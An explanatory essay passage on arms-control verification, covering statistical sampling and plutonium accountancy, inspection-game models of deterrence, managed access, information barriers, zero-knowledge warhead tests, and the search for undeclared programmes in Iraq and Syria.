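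The formula's derivation assumes that all the items contain the same amount and that a cheat takes the same amount from each one it falsifies, as *An innovative training course on sampling plans using virtual reality* explains. If a few cans hold 4 kg, a cheat will choose those, so inspectors group similar items and calculate a sample size for each group. A cheat could also take 80 g from each of the 100 cans. All of them would then be false, but each would be only 8% short, which a quick radiation reading might not detect. To address this, inspectors can test many items roughly for missing contents and measure a few precisely.

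### Balancing the books at a plutonium plant

Sampling works for things that stay in cans. In a reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent reactor fuel to extract the plutonium, the material flows through pipes and tanks as a liquid. The operator keeps accounts instead, much as a bank does. For each period it calculates

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

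If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and ends with 570 kg, then 30 kg is unaccounted for. Inspectors independently check some of the operator's measurements to make sure nobody has made them up.

The 30 kg may not be missing. Powder sticks to equipment, some plutonium leaves in the waste, and every measurement has an error. For a large plant, measurement error matters most. If its standard deviation is 1% of the 8,000 kg that passes through in a year, that is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Even with no theft, the books will be wrong by more than 80 kg in about one year out of three.

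To keep false alarms at 5%, inspectors must ignore any shortfall smaller than 1.645 standard deviations, or 132 kg. A real loss of 132 kg would set off the alarm only half the time, because the error is as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. For a 95% chance of detection, the loss must be another 1.645 standard deviations larger. The smallest loss that inspectors can reliably detect from the accounts is therefore 3.29 standard deviations, or about 263 kg, enough for more than 30 bombs.

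If somebody took only 8 kg, the chance of an alarm would be about 6%, compared with 5% if nobody took anything. Inspectors could lower the threshold until they had a 95% chance of catching an 8 kg theft, but they would then accuse an honest operator in about 94 years out of 100. To detect 8 kg without extra false alarms, the plant would have to measure its plutonium to within 0.03%.

Marvin Miller of MIT published this argument in a 1990 paper on IAEA safeguards at such plants, and concluded that the agency could not meet its own detection goals there. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) gives Miller's figure for Japan's Rokkasho plant, which was still only planned in 1990, as 246 kg. That corresponds to a throughput of about 7,500 kg a year.

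Lovett, who had coordinated research on the problem for the IAEA, also thought existing safeguards at these plants were ineffective, but he believed safeguards there could work. In an article in Physics and Society, published the same year as Miller's paper, he considered the 1% error out of date and took 0.3% as a reasonable estimate of what good plants could achieve. That would reduce the smallest detectable loss to about 75 kg. He also wanted operators to balance the books every few days instead of once a year, a method called near-real-time accountancy.

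Frequent balances help because less plutonium passes through the plant in a week than in a year, so a 1% error is a smaller amount. With 40 or 50 balances a year, statisticians can also look for a trend. If 200 g disappears every week, no single balance will show it, but the running total will drift away from zero. Lovett cited an estimate that, even with the old 1% error, this method could detect a loss of 18 kg within a week or 24 kg over a year. He thought better measurements would make it possible to detect a loss of 8 kg.

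Measuring more often is a good answer in principle, but practice has been less encouraging. Kuperman and colleagues point out that emptying, cleaning and measuring a large plant takes about a week, so weekly balances have to rely on readings taken while the plutonium is still in the process. They also note that the IAEA was still using an expected error of 1% in 2001. More frequent measurement also won't correct an instrument that always reads slightly high.

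The Thorp plant at Sellafield in England provided an unplanned test of near-real-time accountancy. In 2001 its operator and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate, announced that the system was fully operational there. In 2005 workers discovered that a broken pipe had leaked liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium inside the plant. Nobody had stolen anything, but Lyman reports that this large, steady loss began about eight months before anybody noticed a discrepancy. The accounting staff noticed it before the safety staff, whose alarms were partly broken.

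At a Japanese fuel factory in Tokai, unaccounted-for plutonium had reached about 69 kg by 1994. Most of it was apparently powder stuck inside the equipment. The operator's instrument could measure this powder only to within about 15%, or 10 kg, so inspectors could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity. The operator spent $100 million removing, cleaning and replacing equipment, and in 1996 it announced that less than 10 kg remained unaccounted for.

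### What inspectors do instead

For a time the agency set its standard by what instruments could measure. Its "accountancy verification goal" was the smallest loss that a plant's accounts could realistically reveal, about 250 kg for a large plant. Lovett complained that this figure was based on measurement methods from the late 1960s. The agency had decided in the mid-1980s not to update it because it thought a stricter goal would penalise operators who measured well. By 1991 the term had disappeared from the agency's criteria. Lyman suggests that dropping the term could be seen as an attempt to raise standards or as a way of hiding how poor the accounts were.

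Inspectors now rely less on accounts alone. They put seals on tanks of plutonium solution and cameras where spent fuel enters the process, although cameras can't cover every pipe and valve. The agency also varies its effort by country. Its older criteria set the same frequency of checks for every plant of a given type. Since the early 2000s it has been drawing up a separate plan for each state. The plan identifies the ways that state could obtain a bomb's worth of material, and can set how likely inspectors must be to detect each step. A state with a good record and no sign of secret plants may receive fewer visits.

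Kuperman and colleagues object that this replaces a measurable assurance with an unmeasurable one. Reducing checks on declared plutonium is safe only if the agency would detect a secret plant turning it into a weapon. The objection is strong for a reprocessing plant, where the plutonium is already separated and the final steps could take a few weeks, but weaker for low-enriched uranium, which needs months of further work.

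Budgets also affect how many inspections are considered enough. NTI's *Efficiency of IAEA Safeguards Implementation and Innovation* (2022) notes that governments have often pressed the agency to offset a static budget by using its resources better. Lovett described a less attractive response in the 1980s, when the agency cut its requirements to fit each year's resources and reported that it had met them, so its board saw no reason to increase the budget.

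### Surprise visits

The timing of visits matters as well as their number, because a cheat can choose when to act. Sampling calculations leave this out, since they are based on the assumption that the violation is already in the store.

A centrifuge plant that makes reactor fuel can be rearranged to make uranium for bombs, and an efficient set of centrifuges needs only about a day to settle into its new output. To check for this, six countries working with the IAEA and Euratom in the early 1980s agreed on four to twelve unannounced visits a year to the centrifuge halls of plants up to a certain size, as David Swindle, a technical adviser to the project, explained in Physics and Society. The operator had to let inspectors in within two hours, which gave it time to cover commercial secrets but probably not to remove the evidence of illegal production.

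Suppose an operator needs one month to make the uranium it wants. With four random visits a year, the chance that at least one falls in that month is 29%. With twelve, it is 65%. If the visits always come on the first Monday of the month, the operator can plan around them, and the true chance may be close to zero.

Mathematicians model this problem as an inspection game, in which an inspector with limited resources faces someone who gains from breaking a rule and plans accordingly. According to *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), the field began with arms control in the 1960s and spread to auditing, insurance and pollution. In one of the first examples, which Melvin Dresher published in 1962, the inspector has a fixed number of inspections to distribute over a larger number of periods (von Stengel, 2014).

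The smallest version has two periods and one inspection. Suppose a violator gains 1 by escaping and loses 1 if caught. If the inspector always visits in the first period, the violator waits for the second, and if the inspector always saves the visit, the violator acts in the first. The inspector's best plan is to visit in the first period with a probability of one-third. Violating immediately then gains an average of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. Waiting gains the same average, because one time in three the inspector has used up the visit and the violator can safely act in the second period, and otherwise the violator complies and gains nothing.

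An inspection has value even before it is used. If a country had used its last New START visit of the year in October, the other side would have known that no inspector was coming until the next treaty year began in February. With 30 test-ban inspections to use over seven years, Washington could have inspected more often in a suspicious year, but it would have had to make them last the full seven years.

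### How much inspection deters cheating

Inspectors would rather prevent a violation than catch one. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the ideal inspection scheme as one that leads the other party to obey.

Let *b* be what a party gains from a violation that nobody catches, *c* what it loses if caught and *p* the probability of being caught. Obeying the rule brings 0. Violating it brings *b* with probability 1 − *p* and costs *c* with probability *p*, so the party has no reason to violate when

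(1 − *p*)*b* − *pc* ≤ 0, which means *p* ≥ *b*/(*b* + *c*)

With *b* = 1 and *c* = 9, the chance of being caught must be at least 10%. If an inspection finds only half of violations, the inspector must visit at least 20% of the time. The 10% figure is far below the 90% that the IAEA's advisers recommended, because a large penalty makes up for a small chance of being caught. States often face smaller penalties. Coe and Vaynman assume that a cheat can lose no more than the value of the agreement, and in the example with their model, the chance of being caught must be at least 44%.

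False alarms raise the required detection probability, because a party that may be punished anyway has less reason to obey. If an honest party faces the penalty with probability α, the condition becomes *p* ≥ (*b* + α*c*)/(*b* + *c*). With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the required probability rises from 10% to 14.5%. At the 8,000 kg plutonium plant, the yearly accounts reach that probability only for a loss of about 47 kg, or nearly six significant quantities. The calculation overstates the problem a little, since in practice an alarm leads to an investigation before any penalty, but it shows why the agency needs seals and cameras there.

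So far the inspection rate has been fixed. But inspectors also make choices, and visits cost them money. Suppose an inspection costs the inspector 1, an undetected violation does 20 of damage, and an inspection still catches half of all violations and prevents the damage from those. In each cell the inspector's average payoff comes first:

| | Party obeys | Party violates |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector stays away** | 0, 0 | −20, +1 |
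| **Inspector visits** | −1, 0 | −11, −4 |

If the two sides choose at the same time, neither can settle on one action. If the party never violated, the inspector would have no reason to pay for visits, but without visits the party would gain by violating. In equilibrium, each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its two options. The inspector visits 20% of the time, so the party gains nothing on average by violating. The party violates 10% of the time, so the average damage a visit prevents equals the cost of the visit.

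If the penalty rises from 9 to 19, the inspector needs to visit only 10% of the time to make violation unprofitable. But the party still violates 10% of the time, because its violation rate depends on the inspector's costs, which the penalty does not affect. The heavier penalty makes cheating less attractive, but the inspector responds by visiting less, and the two effects cancel out. Cheaper or more accurate inspections would reduce violations in this game.

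The result changes if the inspector first announces an inspection rate and must keep to it. If that rate is slightly above 20%, the party does better by obeying, so there are no violations, and the inspector's average loss falls from 2 per period to just over 0.2. The party is no worse off, because its average gain was already zero. A heavier penalty now helps, because the inspector can promise fewer visits and still prevent every violation. Von Stengel finds a similar advantage in a version of Dresher's game with many periods, where an inspector who commits to a strategy can keep the party obeying as long as some inspections remain.

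The inspector should announce the rate of inspections but not the dates. It also has to keep paying for visits that find nothing, which a finance ministry may regard as waste. A treaty quota or a budget fixed for several years makes the promise to keep inspecting at that rate more believable, while criteria that an agency rewrites every year to fit its budget make it less so. The model assumes that companies calculate correctly, so field experiments are needed to find out how strongly real companies respond to more frequent inspections.

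### Assumptions that fail

The sampling formula needs a known *N*. If a state declares 100 cans and keeps ten undeclared ones in another building, inspectors can check all 100 and have no chance of finding the ten. Looking for undeclared stores takes different methods. In Iran, inspectors have had the opposite problem since June 2025. They have a list of the uranium but cannot say where it is.

Choosing at random is also hard in practice. If the cans at the back of a store are difficult to reach, inspectors will tend to choose from the front, and a cheat will put the empty ones at the back. Hosts may also resist surprise visits. In 1990, about seven years after the six-country project had agreed on unannounced visits to centrifuge halls, Swindle reported that Dutch and German operators and their governments were "still investigating" the measurement technique that inspectors were to use there.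 Operators worried, with reason, about losing secrets and disrupting production, but inspectors cannot arrive at random if they have to negotiate each visit.

The deterrence condition also depends on someone imposing the penalty. The IAEA can report a state to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto sanctions. Suppose governments punish only one proven violation in five, and the violator otherwise keeps its gain. With *b* = 1 and *c* = 9, the chance of being caught must then rise from 10% to 50%. If each inspection finds half of all violations, the inspector has to visit every time. If governments punish fewer than one in ten proven violations, even certain detection does not deter cheating.

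## Checking an item or a site without revealing its secrets

Sample-size calculations assume that an inspector who picks a can may open it and measure the contents, but the owner often has a good reason to refuse. A chemical company could lose business if a competitor learned how it makes a product, and a nuclear-armed state could be in danger if an adversary learned the mass and shape of the plutonium in its warheads. Several methods ease the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, because they show inspectors little beyond whether the owner is complying. Some need only a plastic sheet, and others use ideas from cryptography.

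### Managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors into sensitive sites under rules called managed access. The host may cover or withhold things that inspectors don't need, but it must then find another way to show that it isn't hiding a violation. The convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets out these rules for challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspect site at short notice at another member state's request.

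Suppose inspectors are checking whether a military laboratory makes nerve agent. Before they enter a room, the staff may clear papers from the desks, log off the computers, switch off instrument displays and cover equipment. In exceptional cases the host may admit only one inspector to part of the site. The inspectors can still look at the ventilation, drains and protective clothing, which are probably better evidence of whether the laboratory makes nerve agent than the papers would be.

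A host could easily use covers to cheat if it didn't have to explain them. The annex therefore obliges it to allow "the greatest degree of access", subject to its constitution, and to make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has covered is unrelated to the suspicion. For example, staff might lift one corner of a sheet, or open a door so that an inspector can look in from the threshold. Inspectors must begin with the least intrusive methods that could answer the question, and they may not record information that clearly has nothing to do with it. Nobody on the team may come from the accusing state or the accused one.

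A host with many sensitive rooms can ask the inspectors to choose a limited number of them. If a laboratory has 20 buildings and the inspectors may enter five, they have a 25% chance of choosing the one that contains a secret production line. If they may also see only four of the ten rooms in each building, their chance of reaching the right room falls to 10%. Inspections are much less useful if workers can move equipment after they learn which rooms the inspectors chose. Inspectors watch the exits for vehicles, but this doesn't stop workers from carrying things from one room to another.

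A modern instrument can identify most of what is in a drop of liquid, so analyzing a sample could reveal a company's secret ingredients. The host may limit the analysis to checking for chemicals on the convention's three lists and the substances they break down into. The software then compares the sample only with the patterns of those chemicals, so it would report sarin but not a company's new catalyst.

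Restricting the analysis to listed chemicals protects trade secrets well, but it also hides any weapon that isn't on the lists. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans every toxic chemical intended as a weapon, listed or not. The member states' decision to list the Novichok family of nerve agents took effect only in 2020, two years after attackers used one in Salisbury, England. An analysis restricted to the earlier lists could have missed it.

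Managed access depends heavily on people. Inspectors have to trust their own judgement about what is under a sheet, and the host has to trust them not to pass on anything they accidentally see.

Covers are much less useful when the object itself is the secret. They sufficed under New START because inspectors only had to count warheads or confirm that an object was *not* nuclear, which reveals nothing about a warhead's design. Under a treaty that required states to dismantle warheads, inspectors would have to confirm that the object under the cover was a real warhead. Otherwise a state could hand over fakes and secretly keep its real warheads. According to *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018), fear of leaks has prevented the practical use of such checks for more than fifty years.

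### Information barriers

An information barrier is a set of electronics between a detector and the inspector. The detector measures the secret object in detail, the electronics compare the measurements with agreed criteria, and the inspector sees only a green light for a pass or a red light for a failure.

Russia, the United States and the IAEA worked on such equipment from 1996 to 2002 through the Trilateral Initiative. The two governments wanted a way to place plutonium from weapons under permanent international monitoring while its form was still classified, as Shea explains in *The Trilateral Initiative*. The project's instruments resembled ordinary safeguards equipment, according to *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, a 2001 paper by its technical experts.

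The project used an attribute test, which checks whether an object has properties the parties expect of weapon material. VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* lists three: the presence of plutonium, its mix of isotopes and its mass. Each plutonium isotope emits gamma rays at its own energies, so a gamma-ray detector can identify plutonium and measure the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239, which is low in material made for weapons. Plutonium-240 atoms also split spontaneously and often release several neutrons at once. A neutron counter records how often neutrons arrive together, and the electronics can use this rate to calculate the mass of plutonium-240.

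Suppose measurements show that an object contains 180 g of plutonium-240 and that its ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is 0.06. The object then contains about 3 kg of plutonium-239. If the parties have agreed on a minimum of 2 kg, the light turns green, and the inspector never sees any of the measured or calculated values.

But a host who had removed almost a kilogram would also get a green light. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, point out that once the parties have set the thresholds, the host knows exactly which diversions will escape notice. The parties could add more attributes. A system that American laboratories built to show to Russian officials also tested whether the plutonium was symmetrical. It compared the readings of eight banks of neutron detectors, and an object failed if any bank differed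 from the average by more than 15%. Each extra attribute makes a fake harder to build, but it also means that a green light reveals more about real warheads to the inspector.

A template test compares an object with a reference warhead of the same model. The equipment records a detailed radiation fingerprint of the reference and checks whether the object's fingerprint matches it. A warhead missing a kilogram of plutonium would fail this test, even if the remaining plutonium exceeded the minimum mass. The inspector could also tell one type of warhead from another without learning the design of either. But the equipment has to handle much more secret data, and everybody has to believe that the reference is a real warhead.

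Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, developed systems of both kinds. Its *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)* (2007) records that the laboratory tested its attribute system in 1999 at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles American warheads.

### Who can trust the box?

Both sides have reason to suspect an information barrier. The host fears that a hidden memory chip or transmitter could carry the measurements out of the building, and the inspector fears that a hidden switch could let the host turn on the green light. Specialists call the host's check certification and the inspector's check authentication. The two conflict because the host wants to keep the equipment after it has measured a warhead, and often before as well, while the inspector has good reason to distrust equipment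 that has spent months in the host's storeroom.

A partial remedy is to build extra boxes and choose among them at random. Suppose the host delivers ten supposedly identical boxes. The inspectors choose one to use on the warhead and take the other nine home to dismantle. If the host has rigged one box, there is a 10% chance that the inspectors will use it. If it has rigged all ten, they should find the tampering when they dismantle the nine. The box used on the warhead never leaves the host's site, so it can't carry out any secret data.

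The inspectors can also supply the boxes, and the host then destroys most of them to look for spying equipment. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, suggest that the inspectors supply *n* copies, that the host take apart all but two, and that the parties use the remaining two interchangeably. The paper puts the chance of undetected tampering at no more than 2/[*n*(*n* − 1)], which is 2.2% for ten copies. That is the chance that two particular copies both survive. If a single rigged copy were enough to leak the secret, its chance of surviving would be 2/*n*, or 20% for ten copies. Getting that down to 2% would take 100 copies.

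Dismantling also helps only if the person doing it can recognise tampering. A modern chip may contain millions of components about 50 nanometres across, which are too small to see with X-ray imaging. Other researchers have proposed using computers from the 1980s, whose chips are simpler and coarser. Kowitt and colleagues note that this reduces the problem but does not remove it, because somebody still has to check the software.

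### What the two initiatives achieved

The Trilateral Initiative planned to use information barriers only until the plutonium was converted to an unclassified form. After the attribute test, inspectors would seal the container and monitor it until it reached a conversion plant, where they would test it again. Workers would then convert the plutonium inside a "black box", an area the inspectors could not see into. When the plutonium came out, inspectors would measure it again without an information barrier.

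The plan avoided the hardest question about warheads, which was whether the plutonium in a container had come from one. The three attributes could show only that it was weapon-type plutonium. Inspectors would also have had to trust the instruments, and VCDNP says how to authenticate them is still unresolved. The project ended for political reasons. According to Shea, elections brought new governments to power in both countries, and they decided to "end the effort, call it a success, and walk away". Scientists continued the technical work and demonstrated a prototype for classified plutonium in 2009.

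Britain and Norway tried managed access and an information barrier together. According to Hoibraten (2011), this was the first time a state with nuclear weapons and one without had collaborated on verifying warhead dismantlement. Secrecy was a legal duty for them as well as a military one, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help Norway make a nuclear weapon and Norway to seek such help.

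According to the UK government, the British and Norwegian teams negotiated the scope of the inspection and toured the facilities in December 2008. In June 2009, inspectors followed the dismantlement of one imaginary warhead at a site in Norway. The countries swapped their real roles, with Norwegians as the nuclear-armed host and the British as the inspectors. The exercise let them practise escorts, searches and seals without putting a real design at risk. It couldn't show whether the equipment would identify a real warhead, because none was used.

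Britain and Norway also designed an information barrier together, to test for weapons-grade plutonium. Joint design lets both sides examine every part of the plan, but the inspector still has to check that the actual device matches it, so the British and Norwegians needed authentication too.

In a similar American and British exercise in 2010 and 2011, players took the parts of hosts and inspectors. Small events could easily disrupt their confidence in the process, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*. An inspector who already suspects the host may doubt a green light even if the box works perfectly.

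### Tests that never record the secret

Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston turned to zero-knowledge proofs to avoid recording secret data at all. These procedures convince a checker that a claim is true and reveal nothing else. Cryptographers use them for tasks such as electronic voting and have proposed them for claims about how AI models are trained.

Glaser and his colleagues explain the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags with the same number of marbles and wants to prove this to Bob without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles in them. Alice then pours one bag into each bucket of the last pair. If Bob finds 1,240 marbles in both, he knows the bags were equal, but he can't tell whether each held 40 or 240. Alice could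 prepare one uneven pair to hide a difference between the bags, but Bob would leave that pair uncounted only one time in ten.

In 2014 the three researchers published a version for warheads in the journal Nature, under the title *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*. A beam of energetic neutrons passes through the object and reaches an array of detectors. Dense parts stop more neutrons, so the counts would normally form a picture of the inside, much like an X-ray. The host cancels out that picture in advance. In the simplest case, with one reference warhead and one warhead to test, the procedure works like this:

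1. The two sides agree on the total that every detector should show at the end, for example 5,000.
2. In private, the host works out how many neutrons each detector would count behind a genuine warhead, and loads the detector with the difference between that number and 5,000.
3. The host brings out two loaded arrays, and the inspector decides which to use for the reference and which for the test item.
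4. The neutron source runs for the agreed time, and the inspector reads the totals.

A detector behind a dense part of the warhead might count 1,500 neutrons, so the host preloads it with 3,500. One near the edge might count 4,000, so the host preloads it with 1,000. Both finish at about 5,000, the count they would reach with no warhead and no preload. The inspector could have predicted this result before the test and so learns nothing about the design.

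The totals will vary around 5,000 because neutrons arrive at random, with a standard deviation of about 71, the square root of 5,000. If somebody has replaced a part with material that stops 300 more neutrons, the detector behind it will count about 4,700, more than four standard deviations too low. A genuine warhead would produce a shortfall that large in a given detector about once in 90,000 measurements. With 500 detectors, at least one would show such a shortfall in about one of every 180 tests of a genuine warhead, so the two sides need to agree beforehand on how to judge the whole array.

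Even the random variation in the counts could reveal something about the warhead. If the host loaded exactly 3,500 counts into one detector and 1,000 into the other, only the neutrons that came through the warhead would vary. The standard deviations would be about 39 and 63, and an inspector who saw enough tests could work out which detector was behind the dense part. The host therefore preloads the detectors with real neutrons, which vary in the same way, so the standard deviation is 71 in both detectors.

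A dishonest host could measure a fake and load one array with its complement, so that the fake would also give 5,000. But the other array must match the real reference, and the inspector decides which array goes with which item. Half the time, the inspector would swap the arrays and both pictures would come out uneven. The chance of escaping detection for five rounds is one in 32, or about 3%.

Glaser and Goldston (2015) presented computer simulations of the method in a talk at Los Alamos, *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*. With a total neutron count of 5,000, the method detected that 543 g of tungsten, about 7% of the tungsten in a test object, had been removed. The fast neutrons used here show shape and density well but are much worse at telling one isotope from another. To distinguish isotopes, they simulated slower neutrons passing through a plutonium ball 8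 cm across, and could tell plutonium containing 93.7% plutonium-239 from plutonium containing 81.2%.

### The experiment with metal cubes

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) reports a test of the idea with real neutrons at Princeton. Two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium under an aluminium hood stood in for a warhead. Seven glass tubes behind the hood held a gel containing tiny superheated droplets. A fast neutron that hits a droplet can turn it into a visible bubble, and a camera counts the bubbles afterwards. The tubes need no electronics while they record, which leaves the host or the inspector much less to tamper with.

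The team loaded the tubes with the complement of one pattern of cubes, then tested that pattern and four fakes. They exposed each arrangement ten times and added the counts. The matching pattern had an expected total of 1,191 bubbles per tube. The team then combined the seven totals' differences from 1,191 into a single score, which should average about 7 for an identical object.

| Object under the hood | Score | Chance that an identical object would score at least as high |
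|---|---|---|
| Identical to the reference | 6.6 | 47% |
| Mirror image of the reference | 453.4 | Practically zero |
| One steel cube added | 132.7 | Practically zero |
| One steel cube removed | 87.8 | Practically zero |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 17.9 | 1.3% |

The first three fakes were obvious, but the last was borderline. If the parties rejected everything below 5%, they would catch it but also reject one genuine item in 20. With a 1% limit, they would accept the fake. More neutrons or repeated tests would distinguish fake from genuine items more clearly.

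Philippe and colleagues also calculated a cheat's chance of going undetected when one of ten items is the real reference. The cheat's best plan is to make the other nine items fakes and supply nine preloads that match them and one that matches the reference. There is a 10% chance that the inspector gives the reference its own preload, in which case every item passes. Otherwise at least one item gets the wrong preload. If the measurement misses such a mismatch 10% of the time, the cheat's chance of going undetected is 10% + (90% × 10%) = 19%. Repeating the whole test independently would reduce this to about 4%.

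The cancellation worked in a laboratory experiment. It was tested with one neutron energy, one viewing angle and no nuclear material, so the experiment can't show how well the method would work on an actual warhead.

Before the experiment, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia reviewed the 2014 design in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*. They thought that letting the inspector choose at the last minute was valuable and could strengthen other tests, but they were more worried about accidents. If the warhead stands slightly out of line, its edges appear in the totals. If the neutron source fails to start, the tubes show only the preload, which is a negative of the secret picture. Repetition is quick for a computer, but each warhead measurement could take from tens of minutes to hours.

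This weakness is serious because an honest host bears the risk. Glaser and Goldston propose that the inspector photograph the detectors but leave the film undeveloped. The host then checks the detectors in private and releases them if the totals are flat. Developing the film would then show whether the host had altered them. If the host refuses to release the detectors, the secret is safe, but the inspector cannot tell whether the table was crooked or the warhead was fake.

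### Hiding the measurement behind a foil

R. Scott Kemp and his colleagues published a rival method in July 2016. Kemp called it "the first unspoofable warhead verification system", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads*. It uses gamma rays instead of neutrons. The gamma rays pass through the warhead and strike a foil, where each isotope gives off radiation at its own energies. The strength of that radiation depends both on how much of the gamma radiation the warhead absorbed and on how much of the isotope is in the foil, whose composition only the host knows.

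Suppose, for example, that a signal is 20% as strong as it could be. The inspector can't tell whether the warhead let through 40% of the gamma rays and the foil converted 50% of those, or whether the figures were 80% and 25%. But if the host uses the same foil for the reference warhead and the test item, equal signals suggest that the objects are alike.

*Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) reports a laboratory test of a technique of this kind. In *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, Engel and Danagoulian (2019) then showed that neutrons could serve the same purpose. Isotopes such as uranium-235 absorb neutrons strongly at particular energies, so the method responds to isotopes as well as shape. Engel and Danagoulian thought earlier proposals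 had not achieved this combination without risking secrets.

The foil protects the secret only if the inspector can't work out that secret from the rest of the data. The 2019 system recorded a full spectrum, with counts at many energies. Kowitt and colleagues, whose team includes Danagoulian, now accept that it is hard to prove that such a detailed record contains nothing sensitive. They address this by combining the foil with a very simple information barrier.

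The device has about 500 ordinary components, such as resistors and transistors, and no software. Each component is big enough to X-ray or cut open, and the raw signal passes through only 15 of them. Slower neutrons take longer to reach the detector, so the circuit can select an energy by counting only during a short interval. One interval, 54 to 58 microseconds after each pulse, catches neutrons that uranium-235 absorbs strongly. Another, 95 to 105 microseconds after each pulse, catches neutrons that neither uranium-235 nor uranium-238 absorbs especially strongly. The inspector sees the two counts and divides one by the other.

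The ratio was 0.372 for a thin plate of highly enriched uranium, which stood in for the real warhead, and 0.482 for a fake made of depleted uranium, a difference of about six standard deviations. Measurements of the enriched plate on two days agreed closely. The team left out one set of measurements because the neutron source's output had varied by more than 15% within a day.

This is good evidence that a circuit simple enough to inspect can tell two very different kinds of uranium apart. Kowitt and colleagues have not yet tried it on plutonium, a complicated object or a fake with the right material in the wrong shape. They have also left for later how to check the detector, cables and power supply for tampering.

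### Is the reference warhead real?

Every template and zero-knowledge test described so far shows at most that two objects are alike. If a state presented ten identical fakes and called one the reference, all ten would pass. Marleau and colleagues saw no way around this within the 2014 design, and noted that every item could be equivalent to an empty container. Kemp's method also depends on a genuine reference, so his description of it as unspoofable needs to be qualified.

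The best available way to get a real reference warhead is to take it from a deployed missile. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) suggests that inspectors arrive unannounced and choose the missile at random. A state that relies on its missiles to deter an attack has a strong reason to arm them with real warheads. New START showed that inspectors could choose a missile at a base, although they never removed anything from it.

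This seems convincing for warheads on long-range missiles. It is less convincing for an old model that exists only in storage, because inspectors cannot take one from a missile, and a reference warhead can confirm only others of the same model. The inspectors would also need to maintain continuity of knowledge of the reference after choosing it. In the 2014 design, the reference has to be present at every later test, so somebody must guard a live warhead, or its nuclear parts, for years in a way that both countries accept. A lapse such as the one in Iran would leave the inspectors without a reference they could trust.

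Chinese researchers have proposed checking warheads without a reference warhead. Lyu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm*, object that templates can leak secrets and work only for warheads of the same design. They would train a neural network on simulated measurements to recognise real warheads in general. The Star's *China unveils world’s first AI nuke inspector* (2025) reports that the team had completed only the first step and withheld specific data because warhead designs are classified. This secrecy is a big problem for a foreign inspector, who would have to trust that the simulations resembled real warheads and that nobody had trained the network to accept a particular fake.

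Better records could help inspectors track a warhead once they have identified it. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a prototype that lets a state prove that its declared warheads comply with a treaty without disclosing sensitive operational data. But inspectors can't tell from these records whether an object in a container is a warhead.

Persbo and Bjorningstad think the search for absolute proof is hopeless. Inspectors may be able to identify a fake with fairly high certainty, but they would have to open a real warhead to confirm it beyond doubt, and no owner would allow that. They are probably right, but this need not rule out a treaty. A state that hands over hundreds of warheads for testing would have to fool the inspectors many times, and a modest chance of detection at each test might be enough to deter cheating.

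Kowitt and colleagues write that no state has yet tried to verify the dismantlement of nuclear weapons under an arms control agreement. Even the INF Treaty let the owners of the banned missiles remove and keep the nuclear warheads before destroying the missiles. No government has therefore had to decide how much doubt it would accept about whether another state had dismantled its warheads.

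## Searching for activities that were never declared

Samples, seals and information barriers can't reveal what an owner has left off its declaration. When Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, it declared 26 sites and about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents. Other countries destroyed the declared chemicals that left Syria in 2014, but destroying them did not show how big the programme had been, as Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* explains.

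Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and its successor let inspectors search more widely. By March 2026 they knew of more than 100 places, besides the 26 declared sites, that might have belonged to the chemical weapons programme, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). In May they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, the Associated Press reported in *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). More careful checks of the declared sites would not have found these weapons.

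### What inspectors missed in Iraq

The IAEA had learned the same lesson in 1991. During the 1980s its inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, a nuclear research centre near Baghdad, to check the fuel for its reactors. In other buildings there, Iraqi scientists were secretly working towards a bomb. Baute (2004), who ran the agency's Iraq office, writes in *Timeline Iraq* that the programme remained undetected for a decade.

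Iraq's list of declared material was mostly accurate. The IAEA reported that when inspectors returned to the bombed site after the Gulf War, they quickly located most of the fuel they had been monitoring. Inspectors also had the legal right to look for undeclared material. The negotiators who drafted the standard safeguards agreement had rejected a proposal to limit inspectors to what a state reported. But in practice, the agency checked each declared facility separately and did not search the rest of the country.

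Iraqi officials later told the IAEA that soon after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, it had also begun a crash programme to make a weapon from the highly enriched uranium in its declared fuel. They hoped this would be faster than using uranium from Iraq's secret enrichment plants.

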